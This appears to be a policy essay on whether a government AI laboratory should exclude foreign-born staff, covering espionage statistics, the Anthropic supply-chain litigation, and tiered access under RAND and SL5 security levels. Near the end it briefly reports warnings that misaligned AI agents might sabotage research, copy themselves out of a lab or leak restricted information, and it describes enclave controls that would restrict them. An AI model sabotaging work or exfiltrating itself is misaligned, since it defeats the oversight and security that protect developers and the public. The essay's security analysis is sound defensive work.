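Compartmentalization would also work for an AI laboratory's training methods and test results, which people have to learn or copy piece by piece. Fuchs passed his information to couriers in a series of meetings over several years. But someone with unrestricted access to model weights could copy the whole model at once. An AI laboratory would therefore need stricter limits on access to the weights than Los Alamos placed on its physicists, who could read one another's reports.

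Several conditions that made the waivers safer are absent today. Most of the émigrés had fled the enemy they were working against, and many were Jews or had Jewish families. Chinese researchers have mostly come to the United States to study or work, and China, the largest foreign source of leading AI researchers, is also the main US rival. But a scientist's flight from Germany revealed little about his other loyalties. Fuchs had also fled the Nazis, and he passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, then an American ally.

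The Army also had powers over its scientists that a modern laboratory would lack. It censored mail at Los Alamos. When it suspected staff at the Berkeley laboratory of passing information to Soviet officials, it had them dismissed and drafted some into non-sensitive military posts where it could watch them. Physicists who disliked the restrictions had few alternatives because no private company was building a bomb, whereas AI researchers today can join one of several frontier labs or a startup.

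The historical record also contains few well-documented cases. Besides Fermi, Szilard and Rotblat, the project's prominent non-citizens included Emilio Segrè, an Italian citizen until 1944 who led a group at Los Alamos, and Niels Bohr, a Danish consultant there. No good evidence has emerged that any of these five spied, but five people are too few to support much of a conclusion about a larger group. If one in ten people admitted this way were a spy, five chosen at random would still have about a 59 percent chance of all being loyal.

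## Whether excluding foreign-born staff reduces theft and espionage

Excluding non-citizens would probably make a government AI laboratory less likely to employ a spy, because foreign-born people account for a disproportionate share of known spies in the United States. Under plausible assumptions, it would also remove hundreds of innocent people for each spy it kept out. It would not stop remote hackers or American-born insiders. The case for exclusion is strongest when a theft would be extremely damaging and a rival could not get the same material another way.

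### The argument from compulsion

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Partly for this reason, the senators who wrote to the Energy Department in January 2026 thought better vetting would not be enough.

China's intelligence law supports a restriction based on citizenship, because Chinese people lose their nationality when they naturalize elsewhere. But pressure on relatives can continue after naturalization, as Gladstone AI's sources warned. Beijing could also apply such pressure without an intelligence law, so the law's wording matters less than whether the Chinese authorities can reach the researcher's loved ones.

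A fixed rule also has a practical advantage when investigators cannot check a person's past in China. If one mistake could be disastrous and officials cannot reliably spot it, they may reasonably prefer a fixed rule even if it wrongly refuses many people.

There is little evidence on how often Beijing compels researchers. There appears to be no public count of AI lab employees whom China has pressured into stealing, though successful coercion would probably stay secret. Gladstone's 2025 warnings also covered weaknesses unrelated to nationality. Former OpenAI researchers told the consultancy about a security flaw that staff had reported internally and the company had left unfixed for months. An insider from any country might have exploited it.

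### The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic

In March 2026, the US government cited Anthropic's foreign staff while defending its decision to label the company a supply chain risk. In a court declaration, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens, to build its models. He argued that this increased the risk from adversaries because the Chinese employees might comply with China's National Intelligence Law. He considered the risk smaller at other leading labs because of their security assurances and their leaders' conduct.

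Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied in his own declaration that company staff had been through government clearance vetting. To his knowledge, Anthropic was the only American AI company whose cleared employees had built models for classified systems. This answers the concern well for the people who worked on those models but less well for the rest of the workforce, since the government models probably draw on methods that uncleared staff developed.

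Michael's distinction between labs is also hard to support from public evidence. OpenAI also employs many people educated in China, according to The Economist's count of the GPT-5 credits. If nationality creates the risk, trustworthy executives do not remove it, because Beijing would press the employees rather than their managers. Better security could reduce the risk, but no public comparison shows that Anthropic's was worse.

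The courts have not settled this question. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites Michael's declarations but does not discuss his argument about foreign staff. Lin found that the government had retreated from its technical claims, leaving "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic, and that it had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

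Her order contains some indirect evidence about the workforce. DCSA had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk before March 2, 2026. If officials had considered the foreign staff an intolerable danger, they would have had ample opportunity to object before then, although a facility clearance does not mean they approved every employee.

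A second court reached the opposite result under a different procurement law. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The reported grounds do not include the nationality of Anthropic's employees.

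On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three earlier cases. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision. Neither ruling gives the government a precedent for treating a lab as dangerous because it employs Chinese citizens.

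Both cases also concerned sabotage more than theft. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might supply a deliberately corrupted model. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and that the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. These tests would not reveal whether an employee had copied the model and sent it abroad.

### Linwei Ding and other prosecuted thefts

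The best-documented theft from a frontier lab was committed by Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets in March 2024 and added economic espionage charges in 2025. A San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of each in January 2026.

Ding took more than 1,000 files between May 2022 and spring 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models, but did not include model weights. He pasted material into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

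During this period, a Chinese startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own AI company in China. Google noticed another upload in December 2023, while he was in China, but he told an investigator that he wanted the files only as a record of his work. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his company. It then searched his upload history and found the earlier thefts. A colleague had also been scanning his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work.

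A citizens-only rule would have kept Ding out of a government AI laboratory. But the known facts suggest that he acted more from ambition than under coercion. He wanted to run a company, and he told a Shanghai talent program that he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure. Google might also have caught him months earlier by checking large transfers to personal accounts and investigating why he appeared to be entering an office in California while he was in Beijing.

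Other cases show that employees do not always steal for a foreign government. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 to taking files from Apple's self-driving car project before he was due to join a Chinese carmaker. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, pleaded guilty in 2020 to taking a file from Google's self-driving project, and Uber, an American rival, bought the company he founded after leaving. A few prosecutions cannot show how common theft is in any group.

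### Known spies by birthplace and citizenship

Larger datasets do show higher rates among foreign-born people. The Cato Institute's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) identified 1,485 people who spied or committed related crimes on US soil from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born and 12 had unknown origins. Immigrants made up about 12 percent of the population in those years, so their rate per person was about 11 times the native-born rate.

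Nowrasteh's definition covers the theft of government secrets, commercial spying, and related offenses such as illegal exports. Companies were the victims in only about 16 percent of cases. The foreign-born total also combines naturalized citizens with non-citizens, so it does not measure how much of the risk a citizenship rule would remove.

*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008), a Defense Department study, examined 173 Americans involved in espionage since 1947. About 35 percent of those who began after 1990 were naturalized citizens. Naturalized people were roughly 5 percent of US citizens at the time, which would make their rate about ten times that of other citizens. But only a few dozen people in the study began after 1990, and the proper comparison is with the naturalized share of people who had access to secrets, which nobody has published. That share could be well above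 5 percent, because agencies often hire immigrants for their languages.

The study covers only Americans, so it cannot provide a rate for non-citizens. If foreign ties are the real concern, a citizenship requirement is a poor way to screen for them, because many of the offenders with such ties had already naturalized. Most of the Americans in the study who began spying after 1990 were born in the United States.

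Both datasets count only people whom the authorities identified. The figures understate the foreign risk if Chinese intelligence is more careful, and so harder to catch, than people who steal for themselves, and overstate it if investigators scrutinize Chinese-born scientists more closely than others. Even the historical counts are incomplete, since Theodore Hall escaped public exposure for about 50 years.

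### How many innocent people exclusion removes

One group can pose a much higher risk than another and still consist almost entirely of innocent people. The lab in the earlier example has 1,000 technical staff, 450 of them non-citizens. Suppose that one citizen in 5,000 would spy for a foreign government within five years, and that the rate for non-citizens is ten times higher, at one in 500.

The 450 non-citizens would then include 0.9 spies on average, and the 550 citizens would include 0.11. Excluding all the non-citizens would cut the chance of employing at least one spy from about 64 percent to 10 percent, but it would also exclude 499 innocent people for every spy. Someone responsible only for security would emphasize the lower risk, while someone responsible for building the model would emphasize the loss of innocent staff.

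These rates are hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on them. The table keeps the tenfold difference but varies the underlying risk. It values each innocent person's lost work at $6 million, based on the $1.2 million a year that Anthropic spends on its average employee. The last column shows how much a theft would have to cost for exclusion to break even if every spy succeeded.

| Citizens who would spy | Non-citizens who would spy | Innocent people removed per spy avoided | Break-even cost of a theft |
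|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4,999 | $30 billion |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 499 | $3 billion |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 49 | $0.3 billion |

Known espionage is rarer than even the top row implies. A later edition of the Defense Department study counted 209 American offenders in 69 years, about three a year, in a country where millions of people have held clearances. But many spies are never caught, and frontier model weights would be a much more attractive target than most classified files.

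If stolen weights gave China a military advantage or erased a lead that had cost $100 billion to build, exclusion would be worth its cost in every row of the table. That cost could be higher than the table suggests, though, because a leading researcher may be worth far more than $6 million and could join a competitor after leaving. The break-even cost of a theft also doubles if there is a 50 percent chance that China would have obtained the weights some other way.

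By the same arithmetic, a narrower rule is better than a ban on all non-citizens. Suppose that 150 of the 450 are Chinese citizens and that 0.8 of the 0.9 expected spies are in this group. Excluding them would remove about 187 innocent people per spy avoided, compared with about 3,000 for excluding the other 300, who might be British, Canadian or Indian. The present clearance rule excludes both groups, with rare exceptions.

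Information about individuals could improve the trade-off further. If vetting could pick out 45 non-citizens who included half the expected spies, removing them would mean losing 99 innocent people for each spy avoided, compared with 499 if the whole group were removed. The government has taken a small step toward providing such information. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed security agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their most advanced models. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help, according to Just Security. Nobody has yet published evidence that vetting can identify future spies this accurately.

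### Thefts that need no foreign insider

According to a 2024 New York Times report, a hacker remotely accessed an internal OpenAI messaging forum in early 2023 and took details about the design of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where it built its models. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a lab to obtain weights, including exploiting software flaws, compromising suppliers and gaining physical access, as well as bribing or coercing staff.

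A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Yang Zhilin's Moonshot AI, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies would not have needed an employee to steal anything, so no clearance rule would have prevented it.

These routes reduce the value of excluding insiders but do not eliminate it. A laboratory that disconnected its training cluster from the internet would block many remote attacks, and insiders would then become the easiest way in. Exclusion therefore adds the most at a laboratory with otherwise excellent security. If staff can still upload files to a personal account, as Ding did, blocking those uploads would protect against this kind of theft by any of the 1,000 employees without excluding any of them.

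### What the China Initiative did to researchers

The China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, provides the best evidence that suspicion drives scientists away. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2021) identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, but only about a quarter of the cases included economic espionage or trade secret charges. In many of the others, prosecutors accused professors of failing to disclose ties to China.

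Some of those cases failed. Gang Chen, a Chinese-born MIT engineer and US citizen, was arrested in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. His case also changed the behavior of colleagues who were never suspects, a harm that the base-rate calculation leaves out.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities in late 2021 and early 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45 percent were avoiding applying for new ones. Researchers who felt unsafe may have been more likely to respond, and many people who think about leaving never do.

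Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions used records of scientists' affiliations in *Reverse Brain Drain?* (2024) and reported that departures of Chinese-born scientists based in the United States increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic, growing research budgets in China and a larger pool of Chinese scientists in the United States could explain part of the increase.

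AI researchers may be less likely to leave. Most of the Chinese-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 stayed in the United States, even though that period included most of the initiative. High pay at American companies probably helped keep them there. The study could not measure how many students chose not to come, and those students would have supplied much of the next generation of lab staff.

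The effect of a citizens-only laboratory would depend on what the excluded researchers could do instead. Scientists faced the threat of prosecution wherever they worked, but a researcher refused a clearance could stay at a private lab in San Francisco. If the government classified frontier AI training everywhere in the country, that researcher would have to change fields or move abroad, and China could gain their skills as it gained Qian Xuesen's.

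## Laboratory designs with several levels of access

A government AI laboratory could keep most of its non-citizens if it required clearances only of the people who handle model weights or classified data. Security planners call this design tiered access, because vetting and citizenship requirements rise with the harm a person's access could do. A laboratory of 1,000 might then have 150 cleared posts, fewer than the 280 people who are clearable and willing under the central estimate. If officials also classified the training methods, the laboratory would need about 400 cleared people and would be 120 short.

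### Graded vetting under a technology control plan

Companies that handle export-controlled technology already separate their staff in this way. Their technology control plans specify who may access which technology and under what safeguards. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades to employ foreign persons.

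An AI lab has to control more than its files, because an unreleased model can generate controlled information on demand. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. It also proposes three grades of vetting:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Employees who query unreleased models, or test them for weapons or cyber capabilities, would go through a review of their "substantive contacts". The term comes from the arms-export rules and covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there.
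- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and stay under continuous vetting. The lab would judge them by guidelines adapted from SEAD 4.

Almost any researcher with parents in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so a contacts review could raise the same concerns as a clearance application. A clearance adjudicator must resolve doubts against the applicant, but a lab could monitor the researcher's logs and let them keep using a model.

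### RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

RAND grades a lab's security on five levels, according to which attackers the lab could probably stop. It devised the levels for model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends them to training methods.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of staff rules for protecting methods |
|---|---|---|
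| 1 | Amateurs | Few beyond basic security |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, new-hire screening, behavioral monitoring |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Travel limits, reporting of relationships, two-person access |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work |

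The benchmarks list cleared staff only at level 5, where an equivalent form of verification is also acceptable. A lab can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The benchmarks are based on expert judgment, and only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from frontier labs, has drafted a more detailed plan for security level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The plan assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and candidates for the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. Staff at the middle level must report foreign contacts, and staff at the top level accept restrictions on what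 they do after leaving.

The draft keeps weights in isolated "weight enclaves" whose outgoing connections are too slow for anyone to copy a model quickly. It does not set a speed, but at one megabit per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about six months. The same link could carry roughly 20,000 words of text every second, so researchers could still query the model from outside the enclave.

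Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at a lab does not require direct read access to the full frontier model's weights. In his view, the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. The draft standard seems to apply them more widely, because it puts every access point to the protected network inside a "red zone" that only people at the top sensitivity level may enter unescorted. The same network supports model development, so on a literal reading a researcher who edits training code there would need the top level or an escort. The task force may not intend this, since it reserves the top level for people with custody of weights. But a laboratory that adopted the draft as written could lose much of the benefit of having tiers.

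The task force's levels replace government clearances, so a private lab could in principle put a Canadian in the top level. The draft still lists how to screen non-citizens as an open question. The task force also wants labs to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. Contractors currently wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance, so a lab that planned to rely on government clearances would have to start the clearance process before deciding to switch.

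### Government help with vetting at private labs

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop the most capable states. A company cannot search intelligence files, and state law may limit how it uses what it finds. A California employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, whose organization works against economic espionage, told senators that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it assesses.

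In NSPM-11, its June 2026 memorandum, the White House gave agencies until October 3 to form security partnerships with AI companies. Help with personnel vetting is optional, so agencies could meet the deadline without offering it.

As of early December, there appears to be no public account of such help, and it is unknown whether any lab has received it. The lack of one is weak evidence that no lab has. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the partnerships, also has a key role in the government's voluntary model tests, and that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

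Just Security suggests that agencies keep the sensitive intelligence and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would avoid disclosing the intelligence to the lab, but an employee could lose a job on evidence that neither they nor their employer had seen. A clearance applicant at least receives a statement of reasons and can appeal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that two federal agencies design the screening for AI staff, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for any exceptions to employment law that the screening would require.

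AI labs have built up their own vetting. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), an account of Financial Times reporting, says that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs. A citizenship rule would not stop an impostor who claimed to be American, so a lab would need identity checks in every tier.

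### Open research sites and allied staff

The same idea could also apply to buildings. Livermore and Sandia national laboratories, for example, share an open campus for unclassified work with outside partners. An AI laboratory could likewise put uncleared researchers in an open building and let cleared colleagues carry ideas into a classified one. Information would flow into the classified building more easily than out of it, as at wartime Los Alamos.

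Access to the open building would depend on the site, because the ban that could exclude Chinese visa holders applies at the weapons laboratories but not at sites such as Argonne.

Nevo proposes government-owned data centers at level 5, run in partnership with companies as the national laboratories are. They would cost tens of billions of dollars, and only vetted people who needed to be there could enter. Researchers would not all have to live nearby, because the SL5 draft allows offices in places like San Francisco to connect over encrypted links if the offices meet the same building standards. That partly answers Dean Ball's objection that top engineers would refuse to move to North Dakota.

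A laboratory could add some staff from allied countries by using export-license exceptions for unclassified work and, for a few of them, Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) for Secret work. But access for allies depends on politics as well as law. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes a request to delay sharing models until the administration had taken steps to secure US systems. The request concerned outside testers, not British employees of American labs, but a laboratory that gave essential jobs to British staff would risk a similar request about them.

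### Four tiers for a laboratory of 1,000 people

Suppose a government contractor runs a laboratory with the same 1,000 technical staff as the earlier example, 550 of them citizens. The headcounts below are assumptions because no lab has published how many of its employees need each kind of access.

| Tier | What staff can reach | Vetting | Citizenship rule | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Published research and general tools | Identity, immigration status and restricted lists | None | 250 |
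| Interface | Unreleased models, through a logged connection with limits on use | Review of foreign contacts | None, but some weapons tests excluded | 350 |
| Methods | Training code, experimental results and unpublished techniques | Detailed questionnaire, interviews and monitoring | Citizens, permanent residents and citizens of close allies | 250 |
| Weights | Model weights and classified data | Top Secret clearance | Citizens only | 150 |

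In the methods tier, a Chinese citizen with a green card could work on training code, but one on a visa could not. This rule follows export-control law but also admits citizens of allied countries with any necessary license. A stricter laboratory could reserve the tier for US citizens. After filling the weights tier, it would still have 400 citizens for the 250 posts in the methods tier. Federal law generally bars employers from hiring by citizenship, so the laboratory would need a law or government contract that requires the restriction.

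The number of cleared posts depends mostly on what officials classify. The next table compares that number with the earlier low, central and high supply estimates of 120, 280 and 590 people.

| What is classified | Cleared posts | Low supply | Central supply | High supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and government data | 150 | 30 short | 130 spare | 440 spare |
| Training methods as well | 400 | 280 short | 120 short | 190 spare |
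| All work | 1,000 | 880 short | 720 short | 410 short |

Even the 130 spare people in the top row could be misleading, because a person must also be able to do the job. If 28 percent of qualified people are clearable and willing, the laboratory needs about 536 qualified people to fill 150 posts. If only 300 of its staff could do those jobs, it would expect to fill 84 posts from within. However, many jobs near the weights involve running and securing computing clusters, and engineers who already hold clearances are best suited to retraining for that work.

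Keeping the weights tier small would also make theft less likely. The table uses the previous section's hypothetical rates, under which one in 5,000 citizens and one in 500 non-citizens would spy within five years.

| Who can reach the weights | People | Chance that at least one is a spy |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 64% |
| All citizens | 550 | 10% |
| Weights tier with the same mix of citizens as the whole lab | 150 | 14% |
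| Weights tier, citizens only | 150 | 3% |

Shrinking the group to 150 removes most of the risk even without a citizenship rule. Adding the rule reduces the risk further, and the excluded researchers keep their jobs. The calculation optimistically assumes that spies are no more likely than others to seek posts in the weights tier. It also covers only theft of the weights, and a spy in the methods tier could still steal training techniques.

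### Whether core researchers need secret methods

Nevo's point about read access to weights does not extend to training methods. An engineer can query a model without seeing its weights, but someone who designs a training run has to know how the laboratory trains models. If those methods are secret, many of the most valuable researchers need access to secret information, even if few people can copy the weights.

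Methods are also harder to confine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a researcher might explain one in half an hour. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were 16 months behind would need four times as much computing power to get the same result.

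The security case for classifying methods is therefore strong, but so is the staffing case against it. At the Secret level, LAAs could not close the gap of 120 people. If one non-citizen in five comes from a close ally, as assumed earlier, the laboratory has only 90 allied non-citizens, and it would have to show that no citizen could do each one's job.

As a compromise, the laboratory could classify a few exceptional techniques and leave ordinary training code in the methods tier. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that valuable ideas spread so easily that a lab may be unable to rely on guarding only the most important few. Classification might work better for techniques that only a small team needs, such as a way of training a model for a particular intelligence task, than for an improvement that every later training run would use.

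RAND's level 5 would also make work harder for cleared staff, because nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments and AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A laboratory could follow this rule for separate intelligence projects, but applying it within the team that trains the main model could prevent anyone from understanding the whole training run.

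### Whether separation slows debugging and the sharing of ideas

Suppose a large training run starts to fail overnight. An engineer in the weights tier can see the problem, but the best specialist in numerical stability is an Indian citizen on a visa who works in the interface tier. The engineer could send her a few measurements, describe the failure in general terms, or try to reproduce it on a smaller model that she is allowed to inspect. The smaller model would not help with the failures that appear only at full scale.

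If 50,000 chips costing $2 an hour each sat idle for a day while a security officer reviewed the measurements, the laboratory would lose $2.4 million. It could reduce such delays by approving certain measurements for release in advance, such as the model's error rate over time, but a new kind of failure might still require data that nobody had thought to approve.

jhallard writes that disappointing training runs can need intricate dissection just to establish what went wrong, and predicts that clearance requirements would fragment a lab and slow it to the pace of a large defense contractor. That prediction comes from a thought experiment. RAND's experts, who mostly work in security, did not generally dispute that the strictest measures are costly. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it in a particular organization.

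Evidence from organizations with mixed clearances is thin and mixed on whether a lab can divide its work by clearance. The small cleared groups at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that such a group can adapt or test a model while other people do most of the development. They do not show that a lab can divide the team that trains its main model. Wartime Los Alamos let its scientists talk freely inside the fence, which helped the physics but also helped Klaus Fuchs spy for the Soviet Union.

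Private labs have accepted some separation without a government order. Constantin describes closed areas at OpenAI and a Meta building for the Superintelligence Lab that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. But Meta's barrier surrounds a whole research team, so its members can still work together, whereas a citizenship rule could divide the team. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how much such a division slows frontier research.

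### Work that becomes classified after an uncleared person produces it

Officials can classify a result after someone without a clearance has produced it. Suppose a Canadian in the methods tier discovers a training technique that halves the cost of a model, and the responsible agency decides within the 30 days allowed that the technique is Secret. She would still know the technique, but she could lose access to her own notes and experiments. A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) might let her continue, but a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence who made the same discovery would probably have to stop working on it.

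Nuclear information has no such interval, because the Atomic Energy Act covers weapons design data from the moment someone produces it. A model's answer could therefore be Restricted Data before anyone has read it. For this reason, a laboratory should have staff with the right clearance, working in the weights tier, run any tests meant to elicit such answers. Ordinary users of the interface could still get a dangerous answer by accident, which is another reason to log and filter the model's outputs.

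The laboratory and government officials could also agree in advance on which kinds of results the government would classify, and the laboratory could tell researchers before they choose a project. Some researchers would probably avoid projects that might produce such results, but fewer would lose months of work without warning. Nevo suggests using small government pilot facilities as emergency secure sites for models that prove dangerous after training. Moving a model's weights there would prevent later thefts but would not recover a copy already stolen.

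### Whether AI agents reduce the number of cleared people

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading labs, so a laboratory may need fewer programmers with access to its weights. The SL5 draft expects AI models to run research experiments in confined parts of the network, outside the weight enclaves. An agent inside an enclave could also examine a failed training run and send out an approved summary, which would let the Indian specialist help without seeing the model.

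Staffing needs would fall by less than the share of code that agents write. The SL5 draft requires testing and a cryptographic signature for all code before it runs in an enclave, and people would have to supervise that process. If 60 of the 150 people in the weights tier wrote software, and agents replaced 45 of them but the laboratory needed 20 more people to check the agents' work, the tier would shrink to 125 posts, close to the 120 people available under the low estimate.

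Agents can also leak secrets between tiers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a lab's code might reveal restricted information to a user without permission to see it. A model trained on the laboratory's research notes could do the same through the monitored interface. The laboratory would need to keep those notes out of the training data for any model the interface tier used, or run a separate assistant for each tier. Separate assistants would have access to less information, which would reduce the productivity gain that justified the smaller staff.

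An AI agent inside the weights tier would have more access than most employees but no clearance, since the clearance guidelines on relatives, debts and drug use do not apply to software. Thiergart and colleagues classify misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a form of insider threat. They warn that such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. Many of the barriers against human spies, including the slow connection and the rule on signed code, would also restrict an agent.

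If AI agents allowed the weights tier to shrink from 150 people to 50, the chance of employing a spy there would fall from about 3 percent to 1 percent at the same hypothetical rates. Theft would become less likely but would do the same damage, because any one of the 150 might already have been able to copy the whole model. Sabotage could become more damaging, because each person would direct more agents and fewer colleagues would understand the work well enough to notice it.

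Requiring two people to approve any dangerous action would protect against a single saboteur. The NSA adopted such a rule for sensitive data and high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013. But the rule would limit how far a laboratory could cut its cleared staff. Keeping two experts in each of ten specialties on duty at all hours would require at least 84 cleared people working 40 hours a week, no matter how much of the code the agents wrote.
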